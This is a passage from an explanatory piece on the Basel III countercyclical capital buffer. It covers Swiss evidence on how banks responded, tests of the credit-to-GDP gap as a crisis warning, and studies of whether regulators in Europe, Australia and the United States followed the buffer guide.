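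To see how banks responded, Basten and Koch used data from Comparis, a website where a household could pay 148 francs to request a mortgage. Comparis sent each request anonymously to several banks, which replied with binding offers or rejections. Because every bank saw the same information about the borrower, the researchers could compare different banks' offers to the same household and see how the differences changed after the announcement. Their data cover 633 requests in the seven months before the announcement and 496 in the eight months after it. Most of those eight months fell within the notice period.

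Banks with thin capital margins raised their mortgage rates by 2.72 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than other banks. Banks that specialised in mortgages raised theirs by 5.57 basis points more than their competitors. The Swiss buffer applied to old mortgages as well as new ones, and banks could not easily raise rates on existing loans, so the specialists seem to have passed part of the buffer's cost on those loans to new customers. There was no sign that banks turned more people away, as 89% of replies were offers before the announcement and 91% after it.

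Using the same kind of data, Basten (2020), in *Higher Bank Capital Requirements and Mortgage Pricing*, estimated the extra increase at eight basis points, or 800 francs a year on a loan of 1 million. He also found from their accounts that banks with larger price increases had slower mortgage growth and larger increases in capital. This is the most direct evidence that banks respond in the ways the notice period is meant to allow. Charging more gave them more profit to retain, and they grew more slowly where the new requirement applied.

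Auer and Ongena studied loans to companies, which the Swiss buffer did not cover. Using loan records from the Swiss National Bank, they compared banks with many residential mortgages to banks with few, before and after the announcement. Their main "after" period ran from 13 February to 30 September 2013, so their main results almost entirely reflect behaviour during the notice period. The banks with more mortgages cut back on home loans relative to the others, but other lending made up the difference and their total lending did not fall. They lent more to companies, especially smaller and riskier ones, at higher interest rates and fees.

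In monthly data on new loans, Auer and Ongena found that announcing a change in the buffer rate affected interest rates and other loan terms much more than the change itself did when it later took effect. They found no such effect around the time Switzerland passed the law that made the buffer possible. This timing matters for the design of a notice period because banks responded mainly to the announcement and did not wait for the deadline.

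If banks elsewhere behave in the same way, the British calculation above is somewhat too pessimistic. An increase announced in early 2007 would not have been binding by the third quarter, but banks might already have raised part of the capital. The authority could then have cancelled the increase and left banks free to use that capital.

None of the three studies found a rush to lend before the deadline, and the Swiss design gave banks little reason to attempt one. A mortgage made in August 2013 would count towards the requirement in October just as much as one made in October. But if a rule applied only to new loans, a bank could avoid it by lending early.

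House prices responded less evenly. Basten, Briukhova and Pelli found in *Bank Capital Requirements and Asset Prices* that the buffer slowed price growth for single-family houses but not for flats, and that it had no effect in some of the most overheated regions.

All of these studies compare banks that the buffer affected more with banks that it affected less, so they cannot measure a change that all banks made together. There may well have been such a change. Basten and Koch suggest that banks could have read the announcement as a warning that mortgages were riskier than they had thought, which would have raised rates everywhere. Auer and Ongena report a consistent result from the Comparis data, where insurers, which the buffer did not cover, raised their mortgage rates by 8.8 basis points more than banks did. Higher rates from less exposed competitors would also have made it easier for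 banks to raise their own.

It is also unclear how far the Swiss results apply to the usual form of the buffer, which covers all private lending and comes with a full year's notice. Swiss banks could make up for slower mortgage lending by lending to companies. Under a general buffer, company loans need extra capital too, so banks would have to adjust in some other way, and total lending might fall. The effect of the length of notice is even less certain. Switzerland gave banks less notice of its second increase than of its first, but Basten and Koch's data can't be used to compare the two because they end in October 2013, three months before the second announcement.

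## How reliable were the gap's warnings?

In tests on past data, the credit-to-GDP gap rose before most banking crises and gave fewer false alarms than the other single indicators tested. Crises are rare, though, and at the low threshold where the buffer guide starts to rise, roughly three in four alarms were not followed by a crisis within three years. The gap also stayed low before some crises, most clearly where banks lost money on loans in other countries.

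### How researchers score a warning

An alarm is a quarter in which the indicator is above a chosen threshold. The alarm is correct if a crisis starts within a set horizon, which Drehmann and colleagues put at three years. They did not require a more exact date, because they think the timing of a crisis is almost by definition unpredictable and an indicator can only detect the conditions for one. They also ignored the two years after a crisis begins, when it is too late for a warning.

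The missed-crisis rate is the share of crises that no alarm preceded. The false-alarm rate is the share of calm quarters, those with no crisis in the following three years, in which the indicator was above its threshold. The noise-to-signal ratio combines the two:

noise-to-signal ratio = false-alarm rate ÷ (1 − missed-crisis rate)

A perfect indicator scores zero, and one that goes off at random scores 100%, because it is as likely to go off in calm quarters as before crises.

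A threshold of 14 points gives a ratio of only 13%, but the gap then misses 58% of crises. Drehmann and colleagues therefore looked for the lowest ratio among thresholds that caught at least two-thirds of crises. The two-thirds minimum reflects a judgement about how much worse a missed crisis is than a false alarm, and a more cautious authority could reasonably set it higher.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve measures how well an indicator warns of crises without requiring a choice of threshold. To draw the curve, the researcher lowers the threshold step by step and plots the share of crises caught against the false-alarm rate. The area is 1 for a perfect indicator and 0.5 for one no better than chance. It is also the probability that the indicator is higher in a randomly chosen quarter before a crisis than in a randomly chosen calm quarter.

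### Why most alarms are false

Take an invented indicator that goes off in 80% of the quarters before crises and in 20% of calm quarters. Suppose researchers test it on 1,000 quarters, of which 100 fall within three years before a crisis:

| | Crisis within three years | No crisis within three years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| No alarm | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

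The indicator is right in 800 of the 1,000 quarters, yet 180 of its 260 alarms, or 69%, are false. There are nine times as many calm quarters as quarters before a crisis, so a 20% error rate in calm quarters produces more alarms than an 80% success rate in quarters before a crisis. If crises were half as common, 83% of the alarms would be false, even with the same error rates.

The noise-to-signal ratio shows how much an alarm should change an authority's mind:

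odds of a crisis after an alarm = odds before the alarm ÷ noise-to-signal ratio

Here the odds of a crisis within three years start at 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. The ratio is 20% ÷ 80% = 25%, so an alarm multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9. The alarm is very informative, but a crisis is still less likely than not.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many of the gap's own alarms were correct. Suppose a country has a crisis every 25 years, or 100 quarters. Twelve of those quarters fall in the three years before the crisis, eight in the two years that the test excludes, and the other 80 are calm. In Drehmann and colleagues' data, a threshold of 10 points caught 67% of crises with a false-alarm rate of 11%, which implies about eight quarters of correct alarms and nine of false ones. A threshold of 2 points caught 89% with a false-alarm rate of 38%, which implies about 11 quarters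 of correct alarms and 30 of false ones. The true balance is probably somewhat worse, because a crisis counts as caught if the gap crossed the threshold in any of the twelve quarters, not necessarily all of them.

So the guide reaches its maximum at a level where about half the alarms are false, and it starts rising from zero at a level where about three-quarters are. An indicator with these error rates would be a poor basis for an expensive measure, but raising the buffer is fairly cheap. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis cite studies whose median estimates put the cost of a 1-point increase in capital requirements at 0.1 to 0.2% of GDP, so a full buffer might cost up to 0.5%. The 2007–09 crisis cost the harder-hit advanced economies more than 10% of GDP over 2008–10. If a full buffer avoided a fifth of such a loss, it would save about 2% of GDP, four times its cost. Raising the buffer at every alarm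 would then be worthwhile if there were fewer than about three false alarms for each correct one. This estimate is crude, but it suggests that an indicator can be worth following even if most of its alarms are false.

### The tests behind the choice

The Basel Committee relied on research by economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, who compared economy-wide measures, bank results and the cost of borrowing. The committee's summary explains why several plausible indicators did badly. Bank profits gave good warning in Britain and the United States before 2007 and in Spain in the early 1990s, but performed poorly elsewhere. In the United States in the early 1990s, profits before tax rose throughout a period of stress, even as banks wrote off far more bad loans. Low loan losses were also a poor signal, because banks lose little in any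 good period, whether a mild recovery or a dangerous boom. A rule based on them would have required very high buffers early in every expansion.

Drehmann and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2011 on data from 36 countries, starting in 1960 where records allowed. They identified 49 crises, of which 36 had enough earlier data to test the gap. The table gives each indicator's lowest noise-to-signal ratio among thresholds that caught at least two-thirds of crises:

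| Indicator | Crises in the test | Crises caught | False-alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 36 | 67% | 11% | 16% |
| Credit growth minus GDP growth | 39 | 69% | 16% | 23% |
| Property price growth | 25 | 68% | 20% | 30% |
| Credit growth | 45 | 67% | 22% | 33% |
| GDP growth | 40 | 90% | 54% | 60% |
| Bank profits | 28 | 71% | 57% | 79% |
| Corporate bond spreads | 4 | 75% | 59% | 79% |

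The rows cover different crises, so the comparison is uneven, and four crises are too few to judge spreads. On the 18 crises with data for every economy-wide and bank indicator, the gap scored 15% and growth in the money supply scored 16%. On the larger sample, money growth scored 53%, while the gap's score barely changed. The gap's main advantage is that it did well on both samples.

Because banks get twelve months' notice, a warning is useful only if it comes in the second or third year before a crisis. With a threshold of 4 points, the gap signalled 83% of crises in those two years, the same share as over all three. With a threshold of 10 points, it signalled 67% over all three years but only 58% in the useful two. An authority that waits for a stronger signal therefore misses some crises that the lower threshold would have signalled in time.

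Drehmann and Tsatsaronis compared six indicators in 26 countries from 1980 to 2012, this time by the area under the ROC curve. The gap was the best single indicator from five years to two years before a crisis. Closer to the crisis, the debt service ratio did better, so it would suit a policy that takes effect quickly. This ratio is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments.

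Economists chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 to fit the crisis they had just lived through. That is less true of the gap itself, which Borio and Lowe proposed in 2002, five years before the crisis began. The gap therefore passed a test on events its inventors had not seen, which few economic indicators have done.

### Before the crisis, country by country

The Basel Committee's annex lists the gap in each of the five years before 24 crises. These are the yearly averages, in percentage points, for five of them:

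| Start of crisis | Five years before | Four years | Three years | Two years | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2007 Q3 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| Britain, 2007 Q3 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| Japan, 1992 Q4 | 12.0 | 12.1 | 11.8 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| Switzerland, 2007 Q4 | −14.0 | −9.4 | −4.8 | −1.9 | 1.2 |
| Germany, 2007 Q3 | −0.4 | −4.0 | −7.4 | −7.6 | −11.2 |

Britain's gap gave close to the warning the committee wanted. It crossed 2 points about three years before the crisis and kept rising, although the earlier calculations showed how much delays in the data could still reduce the buffer.

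Five years before the crisis, the US gap was already above 9 percentage points, which gives a buffer guide of about 2.3%. Banks would have had ample time to build the buffer. But under a three-year horizon, the alarms in the fourth and fifth years before the crisis count as false, even though most people would say they were right. An authority that raised the buffer in 2002 would also have had to defend it through five years without a crisis.

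The gap had a different weakness in Japan. For three years it was high enough to put the buffer guide at its 2.5% maximum, but it then fell as credit slowed. On yearly averages, the guide would have dropped to about 1.6% and then to 0.1% in the year before the crisis. A regulator who followed it down would have released nearly all the capital before banks needed it. This is why Drehmann and Tsatsaronis want an indicator to be stable as well as early.

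The gap gave no warning for Germany. Its yearly average was negative in all five years and fell each year as the crisis approached. German banks, like the Swiss ones, lost money mainly on lending abroad, notably to American borrowers, and the gap measures only domestic credit.

But the buffer rate depends on the borrower's country, so a German bank with American loans would have faced the American rate on those loans. Drehmann and colleagues estimated the buffer each country's banks would have had to hold given their foreign lending, and found that this estimate captured the German and Swiss problems better. The protection would depend on how the bank's lending was spread across countries. If a tenth of the relevant lending is in the United States, a 2.5% rate there adds only 0.25 percentage points to the bank's requirement, however risky those loans are.

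The committee grouped the German crisis with the Swiss one and said it had used some judgement in sorting the cases. Treating imported crises separately is sensible for studying credit booms, but it makes the indicator look better than it would to a German regulator, who must deal with a banking crisis wherever the losses began.

Germany also had the best-known disputed false alarm. Its gap averaged about 8 points in 1997, 9 in 1998, 11 in 1999 and 10 in 2000, enough for a full or nearly full buffer. No crisis followed within three years, so the test counts these alarms as errors. The committee points out that German banks came under severe strain in the early 2000s, though without a full-blown crisis. Extra capital would have been useful to them. But anyone who decides to count "severe strain" after seeing an alarm can reclassify many false alarms as correct. A fair test would apply the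 same looser definition to every quiet period too.

### Does the trend have to be right?

Much of the criticism of the gap concerns its trend. Edge and Meisenzahl argued in 2011 that American authorities could not rely on the gap in real time. Revisions to the credit and GDP figures mattered little. But the estimated trend for a given quarter changed a lot once data from later years were included, so a gap that looked large at the time could look small in hindsight.

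Drehmann and colleagues replied that the critics had tested the wrong thing. If hindsight gives a better estimate of the trend, it should also give better warnings, but across all their data it did not. A gap calculated with full knowledge of later years had a noise-to-signal ratio of 17%, slightly worse than the ordinary version's 16%. On the common set of 18 crises, hindsight lowered the ratio from 15% to 10%. No authority can know later years in advance, so the comparison shows at most how much a better method might gain.

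The revisions still matter to an authority that reads the gap as a measurement of excess credit. Alessandri, Bologna and Galardo (2021), in *Financial crises, macroprudential policy and the reliability of credit-to-GDP gaps*, studied 26 countries from 1971 to 2018 and found that revisions were about as large as the gap. They also found that when the real-time gap was high, later data usually lowered it. The correlation between the gap and its revision averaged −0.49.

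An analyst can correct a predictable error. Alessandri and colleagues use the revisions to past quarters to forecast the revision to the current one, then add that forecast to the gap. In the simplest version, the forecast is the revision from six quarters earlier. If today's gap is 8 and that revision was −3, the corrected gap is 5, and the guide falls from about 1.9% to 0.9%. The corrected gap was less volatile, predicted crises better, and would have given banks more capital at the start of past crises.

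James Hamilton, an econometrician, went further and argued against ever using the Hodrick-Prescott filter. He objected that it creates patterns not in the data, that it behaves differently at the end of a series than in the middle, and that the usual smoothing values conflict with its statistical theory. His alternative is a regression that predicts today's credit ratio from its values about five years earlier. The gap is the difference between the actual ratio and the predicted one.

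Drehmann and Yetman (2018), in *Why you should use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, accepted these objections in principle and tested which gap predicted crises better. They used 42 economies and 34 crises, leaving out crises that came from abroad. For the Basel gap, the area under the ROC curve was 0.76 one quarter before a crisis, 0.72 two years before and 0.70 three years before. Hamilton's method scored between 0.61 and 0.64. It did very well when estimated on data from the whole period, but in real time its coefficients kept shifting. During a boom, the re-estimated regression predicted fast credit growth, so the boom no longer stood out.

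Their later version is kinder to Hamilton. Drehmann and Yetman (2021), in *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?*, estimated a single regression for 41 economies together, so that one country's boom could not change what counted as normal there. This version slightly beat the Basel gap, with larger gains in emerging economies and after 2000. In practice, the difference amounts to one more correct quarter in ten years. Whichever method an authority uses, about 30% of its quarterly readings will be wrong, or three years in every ten. (This counts all quarters, with and without alarms, so it is consistent with a much higher share of false alarms.)

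The 2018 comparison included an even simpler measure, the unfiltered change in the credit ratio over five years. It scored between 0.69 and 0.74, and its difference from the Basel gap was never statistically significant. Most of the useful information seems to be that credit has outgrown GDP for several years, which fits Lof and Jylhä's finding that the gap closely follows the four-year change in the ratio. The choice of filter, though important for econometrics, matters rather little for warning of crises.

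The choice of credit data may matter more. In the committee's 2010 figures, which used bank lending for the Netherlands, the Dutch gap was above 8 points in every quarter of the five years before the 2008 crisis. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis used total credit for most countries. They report that the Dutch gap signalled trouble from 1998 to 2004, and they treat the Netherlands as a case where a long boom had weakened the signal by 2008.

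### Recessions and fast-growing economies

The gap can rise because GDP falls. Repullo and Saurina argued that it therefore tends to move in the opposite direction to GDP growth, so a buffer that follows it would tighten in recessions and loosen in expansions. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis checked this in 53 countries from 1980 to 2013. The correlation between the gap and GDP growth was negative but small, at −0.08. When they looked only at periods when the gap was high enough to indicate a buffer, and left out crises and the two years after them, the correlation was 0.02, which is not statistically different from zero.

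Drehmann and Tsatsaronis also argue that the buffer should follow the financial cycle, which is longer than the business cycle, so some mismatch with GDP is expected. This answers the general objection, but an average correlation is weak evidence about the quarters when the problem is worst. They concede that following the gap would sometimes have meant raising the buffer in the middle of a recession, and that an authority that did so would meet strong political resistance. One proposed remedy is to divide credit by average GDP over five years. This reduces false alarms in recessions, but they found that it predicted crises slightly less well overall.

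The evidence for the gap is weaker in emerging economies. Credit there may grow quickly because more people and firms are gaining access to banks. Steady growth raises the trend too, but a burst of lending raises the gap whether or not the lending is healthy. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis found that the gap still had some predictive power in these economies, but more than three years ahead it was only marginally better than a coin toss. They attribute this to the small number of crises in the sample, ten at most. They may be right, but a sample that small also can't show that the gap works well.

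Short data series also make the gap less reliable. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis generated 100 artificial credit series and calculated each gap twice, once from the beginning and once without the first five years. After ten years the typical difference was under half a point, but in a quarter of cases one gap was as much as 4 points higher. The error is largest when the data start near the top or bottom of a credit cycle, as they did in the former communist economies in the 1990s. Economists are still adapting the method, and in 2026 the Eurasian Fund for Stabilization and Development published a modified filter for emerging markets in *Measuring Credit Gaps*.

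### Why a boom keeps the gap low for years

The trend responds slowly to new data, so a short boom barely moves it, but it also keeps rising after a long boom ends. In the second quarter of 2009, the British credit ratio fell by 0.6 points while the trend rose by 2.2, leaving a gap of 21 points. If the ratio had then stayed level and the trend had kept rising at that pace, the gap would have closed in less than ten quarters with no reduction in debt relative to GDP. The actual trend would rise more slowly as new data came in, but it would keep rising for some time.

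If borrowers then pay down debt, the gap can become deeply negative, as it was in much of Europe from 2015 to 2023. Credit would have to grow a lot before the guide moved. A new boom could be dangerous well before the gap reached 2 percentage points, because after a bust banks may have weak balance sheets and borrowers may still owe a great deal.

Four and five years before 2008, Japan's gap was around −15, more than a decade after its own crisis. A low reading in such a country may mean only that credit is lower than it was in the last boom, so it doesn't show that credit is safe.

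One response is to extend the credit series with forecasts before fitting the trend, so that the latest quarter is no longer at the end of the data. Economists at Norway's central bank did this with five years of forecasts, and it worked well for Norway. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis report that another study made the same change and found that it worsened the gap's performance, especially in pronounced booms. Much depends on the forecast, because one that continues the boom will raise the trend and reduce the gap.

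Boum Galiana and Bouvatier (2025), in *Forecast-based credit-to-GDP gaps for macroprudential policy*, tested gaps extended with forecasts and a new "predicted" gap. They made the forecasts with singular spectrum analysis, which splits a series into components such as trend and cycles. Both kinds of gap predicted the early stages of a credit boom well, which is when an authority that must give a year's notice has most to gain from a warning. But the forecasts' accuracy varied between countries and with credit market conditions.

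Others have tried to improve the estimate itself. Kishor and Nguyen (2025), in *Measuring the credit gap*, combine several versions of the gap and give more weight to those with better forecasting records. *Can Forecast Errors Predict Financial Crises?* defines the gap as credit in excess of a forecast based on economic activity. In 31 economies, this measure gave better warning than the Basel gap, especially at longer horizons, and it worked in real time. These methods may well be better, but banks and the public would find them harder to check than a ratio and a trend.

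### Alarms since 2010, and crises that did not happen

Since 2010 there have been large gaps but few crises to compare them with. By the middle of the decade, the gap was far above 10 points in China and Hong Kong and around that level in Canada. None of these large or financially important economies had a systemic banking crisis in the next three years, so by the usual scoring the gap gave long runs of false alarms. Alessandri and colleagues note that two of the main international crisis lists show no crisis for Canada in any year they cover.

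China's case is less clear than the score suggests. Its property developers began to default in large numbers in 2021, several years after the gap peaked, and by then the state had stepped in at several smaller banks. As with Germany around 2000, there was real strain but no event that would appear on the usual lists of systemic crises. A government that controls much of the banking system can also spread losses over many years, so that no single quarter marks the start of a crisis.

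There is a deeper difficulty with any record after 2010. If an alarm leads an authority to act, and the action prevents a crisis, the alarm goes down as false. Take the invented indicator again, and suppose that action after its alarms prevents half of the crises it caught. Forty of the 80 correct alarms move into the "no crisis" column:

| | Before anyone acts on the alarms | After action prevents half of the crises caught |
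|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 80 | 40 |
| False alarms | 180 | 220 |
| Share of alarms that look false | 69% | 85% |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 25% | 35% |

When policymakers act on the gap's warnings and prevent crises, its measured record gets worse even though it is as informative as before. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistic tends to lose its predictive value once policymakers start to rely on it. They add that a weaker link between the gap and crises should count as a success in that case.

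Without limits, that argument can excuse any failure. This is mostly not a problem for the older tests, because no authority was setting a buffer by the gap before 2010, although other policies may have prevented some crises. Later alarms can be partly checked against the buffer's purpose, which is mainly to help banks survive losses and keep lending, and only secondarily to restrain the boom. If the buffer worked as intended, banks should have drawn on the extra capital during a period of heavy losses and kept lending. If the losses never came, the buffer cannot have saved the banks, unless it prevented the losses by slowing the boom. An authority that left its buffer at zero through a long alarm cannot credit it with preventing a crisis.

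## Did regulators follow the gap?

Regulators mostly did not follow the gap. It was negative in most of Europe in the years after authorities gained the power to use the buffer, yet 14 of 30 European countries had announced a rate above zero by late 2019. Norway and Sweden had reached 2.5%, while Italy, Spain and the Netherlands were still at zero. Three pairs of economists have analysed such choices statistically, and none found that the gap reliably explained them.

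### What guided discretion asks of an authority

Under the Basel Committee's 2010 principles, an authority that has published the gap and the guide also weighs other evidence, checks whether the gap might be misleading, and explains its decision, including how it used the guide. The principles also describe the buffer as one tool among several, so an authority may respond to a mortgage boom with a limit on mortgages instead.

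In the EU, the European Systemic Risk Board lists the other evidence that authorities should consider: overvalued property, credit growth, external imbalances such as a current account deficit, the strength of banks' balance sheets, the burden of private debt and signs that investors are underpricing risk. Only the gap has a formula for turning it into a buffer rate, so it is the only indicator an outsider can use to check a decision.

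An authority can set a rate of 1% when the guide is zero and still comply with the principles, as long as it publishes both numbers and gives its reasons. Statistics can therefore show whether rates moved with the guide, but not whether authorities complied with the principles.

Authorities' published explanations varied a good deal. *How Do Regulators Set the Countercyclical Capital Buffer?* (Herz and Keller, 2023) compares several of them. Sweden's supervisor said in 2018 that it placed little weight on the guide because the trend in lending had moved far from a sustainable level. The Czech central bank considered the gap not fully suitable for an economy that was still catching up with richer ones. The central banks of Italy and Portugal, which kept their rates at zero, cited the negative gap first in their explanations. In these cases, authorities gave the gap the most weight when it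 matched what they had decided.

### What the decisions responded to

Herz and Keller studied 27 European countries from 2014 to 2019. They first used a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome, to study what made an authority announce any buffer at all. The gap had no statistically significant effect in their main estimates, though it did in one variant that used older data for some of the other indicators. House prices and bad loans mattered much more. Authorities were more likely to announce a buffer when house prices had risen quickly over five years, and less likely when a large share of bank loans had gone bad.

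They then looked at the size of the buffer in countries that had announced one. An extra 10 percentage points of house price growth over five years went with a buffer rate 0.2 to 0.3 points higher, but this link weakened when they allowed for changes that affected all countries in the same year. An extra point of gap went with a rate only 0.01 points higher, compared with 0.3125 in the Basel formula.

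That last comparison is a little unfair to the authorities. The formula has a slope of 0.3125 only when the gap is between 2 and 10, and the average gap in the full dataset was −20. An authority that followed the guide exactly would have kept its rate at zero whether the gap was −30 or −10, so it too would have seemed to ignore the gap. But Herz and Keller also tested the guide itself. If authorities had followed it, their rates would have been 1 point higher when the guide was 1 point higher. The estimated difference was 0.17 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero but clearly below 1. Herz and Keller call this a "puzzle" because the same authorities had agreed to a framework centred on the gap.

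The reasons authorities gave fit this pattern. *Countercyclical capital regulation in a small open economy DSGE model* reports that 12 European countries had raised the buffer or announced an increase by March 2019, and that most cited both credit and house prices. *Shelter from the storm* (Babić and Fahr, 2019) reviews decisions in the euro area and also describes the limits of the gap and the role of other indicators.

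Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial stability committees and the countercyclical capital buffer*, looked beyond Europe and asked whether it matters who makes the decision. After the 2007–09 crisis, many governments set up financial stability committees to bring together the central bank, bank supervisors and usually the finance ministry. Of the 58 countries they examined, 47 had such a committee by 2017. They put 13 of these committees in the strongest group because each had a legal basis, a single chair, a voting procedure, and the power to use policy tools itself or formally press another agency to act.

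Their regressions cover 2015 to 2018, when 13 countries used the buffer. Faster credit growth made its use more likely, but the gap had no significant effect. The average gap was actually lower where authorities were using the buffer, at −7.9, than where they were not, at −6.3. The table shows the estimated probability that a country had a buffer above zero in a given year, with the other factors at their averages:

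| Arrangement | Average credit growth | Credit growth one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in the strongest group | 19% | 42% |
| Committee outside the strongest group | 9% | 18% |
| Bank regulator sets the buffer | 3% | 6% |
| Central bank sets the buffer | 12% | 18% |
| Neither of them sets it | 35% | 50% |

The first two rows come from one regression and the last three from another. In the last row, the decision belongs to the committee itself, the finance ministry or another part of government. Larger committees were less likely to use the buffer, with an estimated probability of 18% for a committee of two agencies and 4% for one of five. Edge and Liang attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating more members.

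These estimates rest on few cases. Six of the 13 countries with the strongest committees had used the buffer, compared with seven of the other 45. Norway and Sweden, two of the earliest users, were not in the strongest group, and Norway's committee was in the weakest. Countries that suffered badly in 2008 may have wanted both a strong committee and a buffer. Edge and Liang controlled for the cost of each country's crisis and still found that the strength of the committee mattered.

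A revised version, Edge and Liang (2020), *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, offers a better check by also examining the extra capital that countries require of their most important banks. Authorities decide on this surcharge once, under fairly tight international rules. Countries with stronger committees did not set larger surcharges, but they were three times as likely to use the countercyclical buffer as countries with the weakest committees. If strong committees only reflected a country's preference for high capital requirements, those countries should have set larger surcharges too. The published paper, Edge and Liang (2022), *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, again found that credit growth mattered and the gap did not.

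The third study has the longest run of decisions. Döme and Sigmund used data for 29 European countries from 2015 to 2023 and estimated the equation

rateᵢₜ = αᵢ + β × guideᵢ,ₜ₋₂ + errorᵢₜ

where *i* is the country, *t* is the quarter and α is a fixed level for each country. The guide is from two quarters earlier because credit and GDP figures arrive late. If authorities followed the guide, β would be close to 1. The estimate was −0.03, with a standard error of 0.08. Even allowing for this uncertainty, a 1-point rise in the guide probably raised the actual rate by no more than about 0.14 points.

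However, authorities had few chances to follow the buffer guide upwards, because it was zero in at least three-quarters of the observations. On average, European authorities announced higher rates than the guide (0.30% compared with 0.16%), although many countries stayed at zero.

Döme and Sigmund then tried the European Systemic Risk Board's other indicators and concluded that these did not drive the decisions either, which is somewhat too strong. When they compared each country only with its own past, faster household borrowing, faster company borrowing and higher property prices did not significantly raise the buffer. But household borrowing did matter when their estimates also drew on differences between countries. An extra 10 percentage points of growth in household borrowing over two years went with a buffer rate 0.25 to 0.4 percentage points higher, close to what Edge and Liang found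 for credit growth in general.

One of two other factors that stood out was how bank supervision was funded. Rates were about half a percentage point higher where banks did not pay for their own supervision. Döme and Sigmund connect this with the risk that banks influence a supervisor they fund. Only seven countries were in this group: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Romania and Sweden. Four of them still had a rate of zero in late 2019, so the early difference came from the other three. Sweden was the only country where the government alone paid, so anything else unusual about Sweden would look like an effect of government funding.

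The other factor was a positive neutral rate, a policy of keeping the buffer above zero in normal times. Countries with this policy had rates about 1 percentage point higher, and the policy alone explained 44% of the variation. This is partly true by definition, because the policy is itself a decision to keep the rate above zero. The result shows that a few authorities made a strategic choice about the buffer's normal level, and that this choice mattered more than their quarterly readings of the credit cycle.

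### Would the guide have paid for the bank rescues?

Döme and Sigmund also calculated how much extra equity banks would have needed if the guide had been in force before 2008. They multiplied each EU country's guide, calculated from its gap, by the risk-weighted assets of the country's banks. By the end of 2006, the total would have been €287 billion (€289 billion in the paper's summary). EU governments spent about €240 billion on supporting financial institutions between 2007 and 2017. Döme and Sigmund conclude that the extra equity would have been enough to cover this cost.

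The two totals are similar, so a 2.5% buffer is not trivial compared with the public cost of a severe crisis. But the comparison doesn't show that governments could have avoided the rescues, because one bank's equity cannot absorb another bank's losses. Suppose two banks each have a buffer of 10, and one loses 18 while the other loses nothing. Their combined buffer of 20 exceeds the loss, but the first bank is still short by 8.

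The same problem arises between countries. Germany's guide was zero, so the calculation assigns its banks no extra equity, though the German state rescued several of them. The real buffer would have required some extra equity against their loans in countries with credit booms. Estimating how much public money the guide would have saved would require comparing each rescued bank's shortfall with the buffer it would have held.

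Timing would also have reduced the amount. As in the earlier British calculation, only decisions made by the third quarter of 2006 would have taken effect in time. The requirement would have been about €275 billion if those decisions had used current data, €244 billion with data six months old, and €216 billion with data a year old, which is less than the public support. These figures are slightly too low because banks' assets kept growing during the notice period. Many of the largest rescues came only in late 2008, when later increases would also have been in force.

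Döme and Sigmund describe their estimate as an upper bound. It assumes banks would have added the whole requirement to the equity they already had. But a bank with a comfortable margin could have let it shrink and raised no new equity. Banks might also have lent less, which would have reduced both the equity they needed and the losses they later made.

Banks can also pass on the risk. Aldasoro, Barth and colleagues (2026), in *Banks and capital requirements*, matched European banks' loans to companies with the banks' credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. When a country raised its buffer, banks bought significantly more of this protection on loans to companies there. If a hedge lowers a bank's risk-weighted assets, the bank needs less new equity. The bank may be safer, but the seller of the swap bears the loss if the borrower defaults. In September 2008 the American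 government had to rescue the insurer AIG, which had sold a great deal of this protection.

The result also depends on the guide performing as well as it did in that crisis, which the committee had already seen when it chose the thresholds. *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (Wezel, 2019) finds that in EU countries the gap is not always the best indicator for covering unexpectedly large loan losses. The calculation still helps answer the common complaint that the gap moves too slowly to build a worthwhile buffer, because following the gap would have produced a large buffer in 2006 in many of the countries that later had trouble.

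### Australia and the United States

By early 2020, 17 countries had set a positive buffer, according to *Is a macroprudential reaction function emerging and is it sensible?* (Aikman, Bridges and colleagues, 2021). Australia and the United States had both stayed at zero, but in different ways.

Australia's bank supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, set the buffer at zero when the rule took effect in January 2016. It was worried about mortgage lending and had already begun to limit it directly. In December 2014 it told banks to keep growth in lending to property investors below about 10% a year. In March 2017 it told them to cap interest-only loans, on which borrowers repay no principal for some years, at 30% of new mortgages. It also made the largest banks hold more capital against home loans. By early 2019 it had withdrawn both lending limits.

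A dataset of buffer rates would show Australia as inactive in this period, although its supervisor was intervening in the market that concerned it most. The limits were better targeted than the buffer because they applied to the riskiest loans and not to business lending, but they gave the supervisor no buffer to release in a crisis. Since January 2023, Australia has kept the buffer at 1% in normal times.

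The Federal Reserve kept the American rate at zero through the end of 2024, without introducing comparable limits on lending. Its 2016 policy is to raise the buffer when risks to the financial system are "meaningfully above normal", and it voted to keep the rate at zero in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020. American officials were not following the Basel formula, but before the pandemic it would mostly have given the same rate, because the American gap was negative for years after the crisis.

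The 2019 vote was four to one. Governor Lael Brainard dissented, having argued for building the buffer while the economy was strong and banks were profitable. She and her colleagues had the same data, so they disagreed about how much risk justified acting. The majority could also point out that large banks already had to hold substantial capital under the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which estimate each bank's losses in a severe recession.

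In 2023, regulators proposed extending the American buffer to banks with more than $100 billion of assets. American Banker's opinion column *The time has come to admit the countercyclical capital buffer can't work* says the existing rule covers banks with more than $250 billion of assets or $10 billion of foreign exposures. The column argues that regulators should consider abolishing the buffer, and that stress tests are one of the reforms that did work.

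### Inaction or sensible distrust?

Authorities may have ignored the gap because raising the buffer is unpleasant, or because they had good reasons to doubt the indicator.

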